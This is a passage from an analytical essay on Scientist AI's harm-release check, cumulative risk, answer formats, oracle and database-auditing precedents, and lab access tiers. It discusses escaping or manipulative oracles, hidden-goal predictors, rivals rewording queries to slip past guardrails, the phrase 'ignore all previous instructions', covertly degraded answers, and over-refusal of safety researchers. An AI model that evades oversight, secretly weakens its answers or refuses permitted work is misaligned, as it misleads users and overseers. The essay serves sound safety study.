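4. Convert both probabilities of harm to log-odds and calculate how much releasing *q* adds.
5. Return "noprediction" if the increase is α or more. Otherwise, release *q*.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

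log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, and 1% has about −4.6. The code compares α with this quantity:

excess risk = log-odds P(*H* | *c*, release *q*) − log-odds P(*H* | *c*, "noprediction")

The context, *c*, usually includes the conditions stated in the query. Bengio and colleagues don't give a value for α, so the examples below use 0.1.

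LawZero illustrates the check with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the probability at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance of harm if the system releases that number, so the system returns "noprediction". The formula also needs the probability of harm without the answer, which LawZero doesn't give. If it is 1%, the excess risk is about 3.7, far above the threshold. If it is 29% because the user is very determined, the excess is only 0.05, and the system would release the answer.

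The check measures only the harm that releasing an answer would cause. A confident answer about a very powerful agent can also be a sign of danger, because a Predictor able to give one probably exists in a world with advanced AI, where rivals are more likely to build dangerous agents anyway. The check doesn't count this correlation against the answer, because it compares releasing the answer with withholding it in the same world.

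Using log-odds makes the check stricter about rare harms than about likely ones. The table shows how far an answer can raise the probability of harm before it reaches a threshold of 0.1.

| Probability of harm without the answer | Limit with the answer | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 |
| 30% | 32.1% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |

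This is a drawback when the harm is spillover, because if a rival already has a 30% chance of building a dangerous agent, the threshold allows about 20 times as large an increase in that chance as it would if the chance were 1%.

The check can also miss increases in the risk of very rare harms. Probabilities of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the design replaces any probability below a small cut-off with the cut-off itself, and does the same near 100%. If the cut-off were 0.1%, an answer that raised the probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in 2,000 would appear to add no risk.

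### Checking a design query

Suppose a safety researcher asks whether design D would work and be safe, and *H* is "a rival builds a dangerous agent within three years". In the toxin example, the user who asks could also do the harm, but here it depends on people who may never have used the Predictor. Someone has to publish or leak the answer, a rival has to notice it and devote chips to it, and the resulting agent has to be dangerous.

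Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has a 50% chance of seeing the answer and a 20% chance of using it if they see it. If using it adds 1 percentage point to the probability of *H*, releasing the answer adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1 points. If the probability starts at 10%, the excess risk is 0.01, so the system releases the answer. If using the design adds 10 points instead, the probability rises from 10% to 11%, the excess risk is 0.106, and the system withholds the answer.

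The result therefore depends on how much one idea would help a rival, which is very hard to estimate. Christiano and his critic couldn't agree on how much RLHF had sped up AI development even after ChatGPT came out. The Predictor would have to make such estimates in advance, about companies and governments that keep their plans secret. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the training data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

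At a starting point of 10%, even an error of one percentage point in either estimate changes the excess risk by about 0.1, as much as the threshold itself. Some of the error should cancel out, because the same network answers two almost identical questions. Bengio and colleagues also recommend choosing a low threshold α to allow for errors, but this blocks more of the answers that safety researchers need.

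Another gap is that the formula covers only the number *q*. The system can also return the Explainer's intermediate statements, and an explanation can reveal far more than a probability does. The code could check the harm of releasing an explanation in the same way, as a separate action, but the published definition doesn't include this step.

Releasing an answer can also make it true. Suppose someone asks how likely a rival is to adopt design D next year. An answer of 5% may lead rivals to ignore the design, while an answer of 80% may lead them to copy it, so either answer could prove accurate. Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding code choose among such self-consistent answers by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted harm. Most design queries don't have this problem, because a design's ability to complete a task doesn't depend on the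 Predictor's answer.

### Choosing the harm and the threshold

Small changes to the definition of *H* can reverse the result. In the earlier model of the race, safety researchers with a Predictor finish in month 12, and the rival builds a dangerous agent around month 18. Suppose only the rival's date is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8 months, and one more answer would save the safety researchers two months and the rival one month.

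| Harmful event | Probability if the system withholds the answer | Probability if it releases it | Excess risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival builds a dangerous agent within 18 months | 50% | 55% | 0.20 | Withhold |
| The rival builds one before safety researchers finish | 23% | 19% | −0.22 | Release |
| The rival builds one eventually | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 0 | Release |

An event with no deadline is a poor choice because the check would miss answers that only make the dangerous agent arrive sooner. A fixed deadline catches the speed-up but leaves out the benefit to safety. The event in the middle row includes both, so it best suits a controller who cares about the outcome of the race. It is also harder to forecast, since the Predictor has to estimate the progress of safety research as well as the rival's progress.

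The choice matters because withholding an answer can also do harm. The formula assumes that abstaining is the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues note that cases where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis. Design queries will often be such cases, particularly if safety research is behind. A check that counts only the rival's progress could block answers that would have helped safety researchers catch up.

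Bengio and colleagues expect vague definitions to make the system more cautious, because the Predictor gives some weight to each plausible reading of a harm. If one reading implies a large risk, the average should go up. But averaging can also hide a risk. Suppose "dangerous agent" has two equally likely readings:

- An agent that could carry out a serious cyber attack. The probability is 60% whether or not the system releases the answer.
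- An agent that escapes human control. The answer doubles the probability from 1% to 2%.

With only the escape reading, the excess risk would be 0.70, and the system would withhold the answer. Averaged over both readings, the probability rises from 30.5% to 31%, so the excess risk is 0.02 and the system releases the answer. The designers could avoid this by checking each reading separately and withholding the answer if the excess risk for any reading exceeds the threshold.

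Bengio and colleagues think that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They accept an imperfect definition because it affects only the release check and the safety analysis, not how the Predictor is trained. That is less reassuring for spillover, because the release check is the part of the design meant to block harmful answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should decide how much risk to accept for each kind of harm, but in practice whoever sets the risk threshold also decides how much everyone else can learn.

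### How small risks add up

Suppose an answer raises the probability of harm from 1.00% to 1.01%. The excess risk is about 0.01, a tenth of the threshold of 0.1, so the system releases the answer. If it releases 200 such answers and their effects add up, the log-odds rise by about 2, and the probability of harm reaches about 7%. Adding 0.01 percentage points 200 times would give only 3%, but equal steps in log-odds become larger in percentage points as the probability rises. After about 460 answers, the probability would be 50%. If each answer's excess risk were just under the threshold, the probability would reach 7% after only about 20 answers.

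A team searching for agent designs could easily ask this many questions. The simple agent loop described earlier makes 1,000 queries in a single task.

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't detect the build-up, and the surrounding code has to track the total. Bengio and colleagues count this lack of memory as a safety feature, since it would make it harder for a Predictor with a hidden goal to pursue a plan over many answers.

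The design allows the code to include a record of past queries in the context, which would make the harm estimates more accurate, but the check would still only measure what the next answer adds. After 199 of the answers in the example, the probability of harm is already about 6.9%. One more raises it to about 7.0%, which is another step of 0.01, so it passes like the rest. To stop the build-up, the code has to compare the total with the original 1%.

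Bengio and colleagues define a separate limit for this, *A*_safe, on the excess risk of the whole deployment compared with never answering at all. They point out that many acceptable answers could together exceed it. They suggest several ways of enforcing the limit but leave the details to future work. Suppose the limit is 0.5, which would allow a risk of 1% to grow to about 1.6%:

- **A fixed share for each answer.** If the controller expects to release 1,000 answers, α has to be 0.0005. The Predictor would then have to distinguish a risk of 1.0000% from one of 1.0005%.
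- **A running budget.** The code subtracts each answer's excess risk from what remains. Fifty answers at 0.01 each would use up the budget, and the system would then have to refuse any answer that added risk, however useful it was for safety.
- **A budget that resets.** Each session starts again from zero. This could work for harms that end with a conversation, but rivals don't forget a design when the session ends.

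Adding up the individual risks is also only an approximation, because the formula changes the response to one query on the assumption that the system will treat all others as usual. Suppose two answers reveal the same design. Each adds no risk if the Predictor predicts that the system will release the other anyway. Both could therefore pass, even if the design doubles the probability of harm.

Other answers are more harmful together than separately. In the earlier example, a searcher needed 10 questions about groups of designs to find a winner among 1,000. The first nine answers don't identify any single design, so each may look harmless. If the check blocks only the tenth, the searcher has about two designs left and can build both.

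The total also has to cover the answers given to everyone who asks, because people can combine what they learn. If several organisations run their own Predictors, they would need a shared total. However, the 2026 safety argument covers only one Predictor and leaves interactions between several to future work.

### Why LawZero expects the check to work

The same network answers the user's question and estimates the harm, so the check can draw on all the knowledge that went into the answer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that today's monitors lack either intelligence or honesty. A small network may be easy for a more capable agent to fool, while a large language model may have goals of its own and approve actions it should block.

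Using one network for both the answer and the harm estimate probably helps with mistakes about the design itself. If the Predictor underestimates design D, its harm estimate will be too low, but its answer will also give a low probability that D works, which would discourage rivals from trying it. If the Predictor instead underestimates how many chips a secret project has, the harm estimate will be too low while the answer stays accurate.

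LawZero also expects common jailbreaks to be less effective. The system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, and its training doesn't reward obeying them. Similarly, a user who writes "I believe" before a claim shouldn't get a more agreeable answer. LawZero says this needs more study, and the safety argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover attacks through hostile queries.

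A rival looking for capable designs may not need tricks, because an ordinary question about safety can produce a useful answer. A rival with access could also keep rewording a question, learning from each refusal, until the Predictor underestimated the harm. Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. LawZero plans to train its own agent not to exploit such errors, but that training would not stop a rival's staff from exploiting them. A refusal may also reveal something about the design, depending on the format of the answers.

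LawZero acknowledges that the safety argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. This is another mismatch with spillover, because a rival may get all the help it needs from a single answer that the Predictor misjudges and the system releases.

### What experiments could show

The 2026 paper argues for the release check but doesn't test it experimentally. An experimental study featured on LawZero's research page tests something else, whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions of Scientist AI will probably not meet all the conditions of the safety theorem, though he expects them to be useful anyway. The C$300 million from Canada and Germany should make larger tests easier, since LawZero plans to spend part of it on research staff and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit.

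Bengio and colleagues propose challenging their theorem by training Predictors from many different starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training errors. Finding many would disprove the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, although finding none wouldn't prove it. Even a Predictor that passed this test could be bad at forecasting what rivals would do with an answer.

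LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail for AI agents, would provide more direct evidence of some harms. If the guardrail approves an action that deletes a customer's database, someone will probably notice within hours. Spillover could take years to cause harm, and the source of that harm might never become clear.

Historical tests would have a similar problem. Researchers could train a Predictor only on data from before the first RLHF papers and ask how much publishing those papers would speed up AI development. They could check some of its forecasts, such as whether companies would adopt the method, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the papers.

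A randomised trial could at least measure how often other companies copy published designs. The controller could take 200 design answers that seem to carry little risk, publish a random half, and count how many designs from each half appear in other companies' products within a year. If the Predictor had forecast the difference correctly, the controller would have more reason to trust its estimates of whether rivals would use an answer. The trial would provide much less evidence about whether those rivals would build a dangerous agent, because that may happen only once.

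## Answer formats that give a safety verdict and little else

The release check depends on forecasting what rivals would do with each answer, which is difficult. The controller could limit spillover more simply by fixing the form of every answer in advance, for instance by releasing only "pass" or "fail".

### How much each format can reveal

An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. A probability rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00, so it carries at most about 6.7 bits. A verdict of "pass" or "fail" carries at most 1 bit, or about 1.6 if the system can also return "noprediction".

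| Format | Most bits per answer | What the answer is about |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | About 200 | Every design that shares the cause it names |
| Number of passes among 1,000 designs | About 10 | The group as a whole |
| Probability to two decimals | 6.7 | Whatever the question describes |
| Pass or fail on any question | 1 | Whatever the question describes |
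| Pass or fail on one named, fully specified design | 1 | That design |

These are upper limits. In the earlier example with 1,000 designs, a safety verdict revealed only 0.017 bits about capability on average.

The last two rows have the same limit, but they differ greatly in how useful they are for a search. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 designs is capable, and the Predictor can identify it. If a rival may ask about groups, they can find the design in 20 questions by halving the list as described earlier, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰. If the system only answers questions about one named design at a time, the rival needs about 524,000 questions on average to work through the list.

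Longer answers make much less difference. With two-decimal probabilities, the rival could ask how likely it is that a design drawn at random from the list comes before the capable one. An answer of 0.37 would mean the capable design is about 37% of the way down the list, leaving about 10,500 candidates. A second question would reduce these to about 105, and a third to one or two.

| Questions needed | Pass or fail | Probability to two decimals |
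|---|---|---|
| Groups allowed | 20 | At most 4 |
| One named design at a time | About 524,000 | About 524,000 |

Restricting the question lengthens the search far more than shortening the answer does, by a factor of about 26,000 compared with 5. Short answers still help when the Predictor is unsure, because the rival could infer from a probability of 0.30, but not from "fail", that a design is a near miss and worth modifying.

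A program asking one question per second could ask 524,000 in only six days, so the restriction has to be combined with a limit on queries. A rival could also use its own language model to rank the designs first. If the ranking put the capable design in the top 1%, the average number of questions needed to find it would fall to about 5,200.

### Closing the loopholes

An asker can hide a question about a group of designs inside a single design. The description could specify an agent that contains half of the designs on the list and gives each task to whichever one does best. This agent is capable if any of its parts is, so a verdict on it answers the question about the whole group. The instruction "Use the better of these two memory modules" does the same on a smaller scale. To prevent this, the controller would have to require complete code and training settings, with no choices left open,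 and set a size limit.

The asker also shouldn't be able to choose the pass mark. Bengio and colleagues note that the Predictor can evaluate statements about probabilities, such as whether the correct probability for a claim lies between two given values. An asker who can vary those values can work out the probability to two decimal places from seven yes-or-no answers.

A fixed pass mark also needs a margin for error, which the paper expresses as a bound on the likely gap between the Predictor's estimate and the ideal one. If the standard requires a 95% probability of safe behaviour and estimates can be off by up to 2 percentage points, the system should pass only designs that score above 97%.

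### Low-bandwidth oracles

Researchers first proposed short answers as a defence against the AI itself. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, is extremely intelligent, wants to escape, and could send at least one message that would persuade people to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can therefore only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe, which in the extreme case contains just "yes" and "no". Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, list the yes-or-no restriction among several proposed controls, alongside physical containment and resetting the system after every question.

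The Predictor isn't supposed to have goals, but a true answer is enough to cause spillover, even without manipulation. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest giving an oracle a list of research projects and asking which is most likely to succeed. The oracle can only name a project on the list, so it has little room to manipulate anyone. But if the list contained the 1,048,576 agent designs, that one answer would give a rival all 20 bits it needed.

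The other proposal, the counterfactual oracle, earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer, which removes its motive to manipulate readers. Its answers can be any length, so it would not reduce spillover.

With both dangers, answers that are harmless alone can become harmful in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a case where messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. If two oracles each give half of the answer, they could assemble a dangerous message together. The proposed solution is to check the first half before asking for the second. That works against lies, but checking that an answer is correct doesn't make it less useful to a rival.

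### What databases reveal through totals

A closer precedent is the protection of statistical databases, such as hospital records, where researchers want totals but nobody should learn about individual patients. The equivalent for design queries is an aggregate result, such as how many of 500 designs pass a safety test.

Aggregate answers can reveal the verdict on a single design even if they don't name it. If 412 of designs 1 to 500 passed and 413 of designs 1 to 501 passed, then design 501 must have passed. Refusing questions about small groups wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large.

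Adding random errors to the totals helps only if the errors are big enough. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) treats a database as a string of *n* bits, where each query selects some of the bits and returns their sum. Pass-or-fail results for *n* designs have this form. The paper's attack reconstructs most of the string from inexact sums unless the errors are at least on the order of √*n*. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook's more general statement that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

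For 1,000 designs, √*n* is about 32. If 600 of them hide their goals from testers, safety researchers can still learn from a total that is off by 30 that the problem is common. If only 20 are capable, the same error makes the total useless to anyone looking for capable designs. Noisy aggregates are therefore a promising format for questions about common safety failures. The code would have to reuse the same error whenever someone repeats a question, because averaging 100 answers with independent errors would make the typical error ten times smaller.

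### When a refusal gives the answer away

Refusing to answer can also leak information. In *Query Auditing*, a lecture by Shmatikov, a database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor blocks any answer that would reveal one of them. A user asks for their sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. That answer would reveal a secret only if all three numbers were 5, so the refusal reveals all of them.

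*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed a solution. An auditor is simulatable if someone who has seen only the questions and the earlier answers could work out whether it will refuse, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data. In the example, the auditor would refuse to give the largest number whenever the sum was 15, even if the numbers were 2, 4 and 9, because three 5s would also fit what the user knows. A simulatable auditor therefore refuses many questions it could have answered safely.

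The Predictor's release check isn't simulatable, because its decision depends on the answer. In the example with 1,000 designs, suppose the check withholds "yes" for the 10 that work and are safe but releases "no" for the other 990. A rival who knows this can read "noprediction" as "yes".

The check can't easily correct this, because it compares the harm of an answer with the harm of "noprediction". If rivals read both as "yes", they are equally harmful, so the answer adds no risk and the check releases it. But if the check always released such answers, a refusal would no longer mean "yes", and withholding the answers would appear worthwhile again.

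A simulatable version would decide whether to refuse before looking at the answer. For instance, the controller could publish a list of allowed question types and refuse everything else. If "Would this design work and be safe?" isn't on the list, the asker learns nothing about the design from a refusal. Safety researchers would lose the 990 harmless answers along with the 10 harmful ones. The controller couldn't use the Predictor's harm estimate to decide, since that estimate may depend on whether the design works.

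Random refusals are a compromise that blocks fewer useful answers. If the code also refused 90 of the 990 harmless questions, a refusal would mean "yes" only 10% of the time. That is still ten times the 1% chance a rival would start with, but far below the certainty a refusal would give without the random ones. The code would have to give the same response to every question about the same design, however worded, or the rival could expose the random refusals by asking again.

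### Hiding the design and proving the verdict

A company may not want to show its best agent design to the controller, who could be a competitor. Cryptography offers two main ways to get a verdict without revealing the design. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the company can read. Secure multi-party computation divides the input among several computers so that no single computer has all of it.

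*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) applies homomorphic encryption to a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The program has to express the whole model as additions, multiplications and rotations of encrypted data. According to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026), this makes the small non-linear steps between the large matrix multiplications the most computationally demanding part, whereas in ordinary use the matrix multiplications take most of the work.

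Private submission also makes restrictions on questions harder to enforce, because without seeing the design, the controller can't tell whether a submission contains one design or half a million. The company would need to prove that its encrypted submission follows the rules, which adds to the cost.

The other cryptographic tool protects the company against a dishonest controller, which might fail a competitor's design without running the Predictor. The controller first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the Predictor's weights. With each verdict, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from that input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

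These proofs have recently become much faster to produce. The table combines figures from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Parameters | Proving time per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
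| Sable | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | 401 billion, with 16 billion active per token | 0.009 seconds | Yes |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Sable also proves the output of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. This version's first choice of token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. A borderline design could pass one version and fail the other, so the controller would have to use the simplified version for its official verdicts.

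FlashProve may suit verdicts better. By default it proves only the single most likely token after a passage of text, which is enough for a verdict of "pass" or "fail". However, Solberg reports results only for 1,024-token passages, which are too short to contain most complete agent designs.

These proofs show that the committed model gave a verdict, not that the verdict is right. Proving that the Predictor was trained as promised would be much harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of even a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses less computation by proving only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For one 512-token test, it reports proving times of 15.7 seconds for its smallest model and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters, though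 these times cover only part of the computation.

Users could also check a verdict without such proofs. Special chips can certify which program they ran, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Several organisations could instead run the same query and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest. However, each organisation would need a copy of the Predictor, which it could then use to ask its own design queries.

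Cryptography can reduce what others learn from a verdict, but not what the person who asked learns. A company could use a proof that hides both the weights and the design to show a regulator that a design with a certain fingerprint had passed. Its rivals would learn only that the company has a design that passed.

### What researchers lose without reasons

A verdict without an explanation is hard to check. Bengio and colleagues argue that explanations make deception harder, because each intermediate statement gets its own probability and has to fit with the others. A hidden error would have to pass all of those checks. The system could still give explanations to a few trusted reviewers, but everyone else would lose this reason to believe the verdict.

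Outsiders could instead build some of the approved designs and test them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of "pass" verdicts are wrong, they would need to test 59 randomly chosen designs and find no failures. That is feasible for small agents, but for powerful ones it would be expensive and possibly dangerous.

People may also read too much into a verdict. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent handling an appeal to restore a video. A safety system gave the agent's proposed action a risk score of 0.0, with no reasons. The agent concluded that all the procedural conditions were satisfied and took the action unchanged. This is only one case, and it involves an AI agent, but a hurried engineer could misread "pass" in the same way.

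This format probably hurts research most. If a design with 30 parts fails, the team can't tell from the verdict which part to fix. They could remove one part at a time and ask again, which would take up to 30 more queries. But a rival could use the same method to learn which parts matter, so allowing many variants of one design partly restores the explanations the format was meant to remove.

How much this loss matters depends on how much full explanations would speed up the rival. In the earlier model of the race, a Predictor that halved the 24 months of safety work but doubled the rival's speed left the safety team three months late. Suppose full explanations have that effect, while bare verdicts leak nothing but cut the safety work only to 18 months. With bare verdicts, the safety team and the rival would finish at the same time, so the shorter format is better. But if explanations made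 the rival only 1.2 times as fast, they would put the safety team three months ahead.

A format between these two gives a verdict with a reason from a fixed list, such as "leaves the test network", "hides its goals" or "resists being switched off". With eight possible reasons, the reason adds at most 3 bits to a "fail". If this format cut the safety work to 15 months and made the rival 1.1 times as fast, the safety team would finish more than a month before the rival. The list should leave out reasons like "loses track of its plan", which would help a rival fix a design that doesn't work yet.

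## Who may ask, and which questions

Short answers limit spillover by giving everyone less information. The controller could instead give full answers to a few people it trusts, or let different people ask different kinds of questions.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach. A developer keeps an AI system on its own computers and lets people use it through a controlled interface, usually a cloud service, instead of handing out copies. People can then use the safe capabilities while the dangerous ones stay out of general reach. The developer has to restrict what users can do and prevent them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system.

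Shevlane treats AI software both as information that people can share and as a tool that they can use without having a copy. But a Predictor's answers are information that users can pass on, so structured access controls who queries the Predictor much better than it controls who learns the answers.

### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | A known rival opening an account | Answers that approved users pass on |
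| Tiers of access | Most users asking the most revealing questions | Whatever the top tier learns |
| Allowed question classes | Direct requests for a capable design | Information about capability in answers about safety |
| Query limits | One account searching through thousands of designs | A search spread over many accounts |
| Logging | Nothing directly, but it helps to trace a leak | Anything users do with an answer elsewhere |
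| Review of unusual patterns | Obvious searches, such as repeatedly halving a list | Slow searches that resemble ordinary research |
| On-site use only | Copying answers in bulk or connecting the Predictor to an outside program | What visitors remember |

Query limits depend on identity checks, because a rival can get around the limits by opening false accounts. Suppose one design in a million is capable, and each account may ask about 100 named designs a month. A single account has a 0.01% chance of finding the capable design in the first month, but a rival with 1,000 false accounts has a 10% chance. If the rival's own language model ranks the capable design in the top 1%, as in the earlier example, 100 accounts are enough to check all 10,000 top-ranked designs in a month.

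Reviewing unusual patterns produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people have access, 10 of them secretly work for rivals, and the review flags 90% of those 10 and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 people who work for rivals and about 50 honest researchers, so only about 15% of the flagged people would work for rivals. Honest researchers will often look suspicious because changing one part of a design at a time is a normal way to find out why it fails and also a good way to search for a better one.

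Requiring people to use the predictor on site would make it hard to take away thousands of answers, but one answer can be enough to help a rival. If the rival has numbered a million designs, a visitor only has to remember six digits to report which one works.

### How laboratories tier access in 2026

AI companies already use most of these controls for hacking and biology. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), its Daybreak programme has two tiers for people who defend computer systems. Daybreak Blue gives them general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen the public's cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI verifies who users are, monitors them, limits them to approved uses and makes them sign legal statements. It also required individual users to use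 hardware security keys from 1 September, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

OpenAI tested models from different tiers on advanced requests, such as combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access and 1.5% for the public version.

OpenAI restricted access further for GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in Daybreak got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days. But only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that this group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI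 declined to name the organisations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Anthropic releases one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to their *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, with looser safeguards for their field. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a programme for life scientists that relaxes the biology safeguards but keeps all the others. A separate programme will relax the cyber safeguards for defensive security work.

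A Predictor could use the same arrangement. One team might be allowed to ask whether tests catch agents that hide their goals, and another to ask about agents' memory, without either having access to everything.

### A limit on questions about AI development

At least one laboratory has limited how much its model helps with AI development. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards against requests to help build frontier language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists pre-training systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design as examples of what the safeguards cover. The company was worried about speeding up developers whose systems pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", which is essentially the worry about spillover.

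*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the first version of the system card, in which Anthropic planned to make the model less effective at these requests without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and policy experts objected within hours, and that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. After the change, the apps passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Developers who connected their own software to the model received a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

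*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives a plausible reason for the secrecy. Someone trying to get past a filter can learn from every refusal but will struggle to learn from an answer that is slightly worse than usual.

This defence would defeat a Predictor's purpose. If the controller changed a probability from 0.80 to 0.60 to mislead rivals, safety researchers would receive the false number too, and nobody could trust the other answers. Openly refusing to answer is better, even though refusals can leak information. The controller could also copy Anthropic's fallback by passing some questions to a smaller Predictor, which would give an honest but less informed answer.

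It isn't clear whether Anthropic still limits this kind of request. Its announcement of Fable 5.1 discusses safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and measures against copying the model, but doesn't mention the limit on AI development.

### Why AI design is harder to fence off

A company that wants help defending a network can usually show that it runs the network. Some defensive work is also easy to separate from attacks. Fable 5.1 will look for a vulnerability, but if a user asks for an exploit for it, Anthropic sends the request to a weaker model. In biology, Anthropic has made its filters much less likely to block elementary and medical questions, but it still sends requests for life sciences research and development to weaker models unless the user has special access. Most people who pass the checks in these fields do not want to attack a power station or make a biological weapon.

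In AI design, many of the people with the best reasons to ask safety questions work for rival developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ safety researchers while competing to build the most capable agents. One of these researchers could honestly pass any identity check, and her employer could still use the answers she gets in its next product.

Dividing questions by subject also has problems. Forbidding "Would this design work?" achieves little if people can still ask whether the design would both work and be safe. Blocking Anthropic's three examples would have little effect on most safety researchers, but it would miss agent designs that only connect an existing model to tools or reorganise its memory. A wider filter would catch more of these designs but would also block more safety research.

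Misuse is also harder to notice than a cyber attack, which has a victim who may report it. A company that trains a better agent with a leaked design appears to be doing its normal work.

### What restrictions cost outside researchers

Restrictions may slow safety research outside the big laboratories. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with safety researchers in the first 24 hours after Fable 5's release. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limit, so they were very hesitant to use the model. Work on training models to be safe, or on understanding what happens inside them, can look a lot like frontier development.

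Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a related worry that academics would be unable to test the model properly or do AI research in the public interest. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling".

Making the limit visible solved only part of the problem. One reader of the *Thoughts* essay reported that Fable had switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader still thought the work was good, and knew about the switch only because of the notice. Goldman quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the visible filters.

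Cyber defenders have had similar trouble for longer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Approval didn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of OpenAI's advanced requests even for users in the Blue tier.

In reply, the companies can point out that filters improve when users can see and report their mistakes. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often than Fable 5's earlier ones, partly because Fable 5.1 now allows searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's newest biology filters fire 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. A refusal also does less harm if a weaker model can do the job, and the review of safety papers discussed earlier classified only a small share as dependent on frontier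 models.

None of this measures how much safety research the limits prevented. Most of the complaints about Fable came from the first day or two, and the figures on improvement come from the company that runs the filters. Limits on a Predictor might delay research more than Fable's did, because a researcher who can't use Fable can switch to another company's model, but there may be no second trustworthy Predictor.

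A different complaint is about fair competition. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's limit to Microsoft forbidding developers to build Windows applications that compete with its own. A controller that sells agents would be suspected of unfair competition whenever it refused a competitor's question.

### Three ways to run a Predictor

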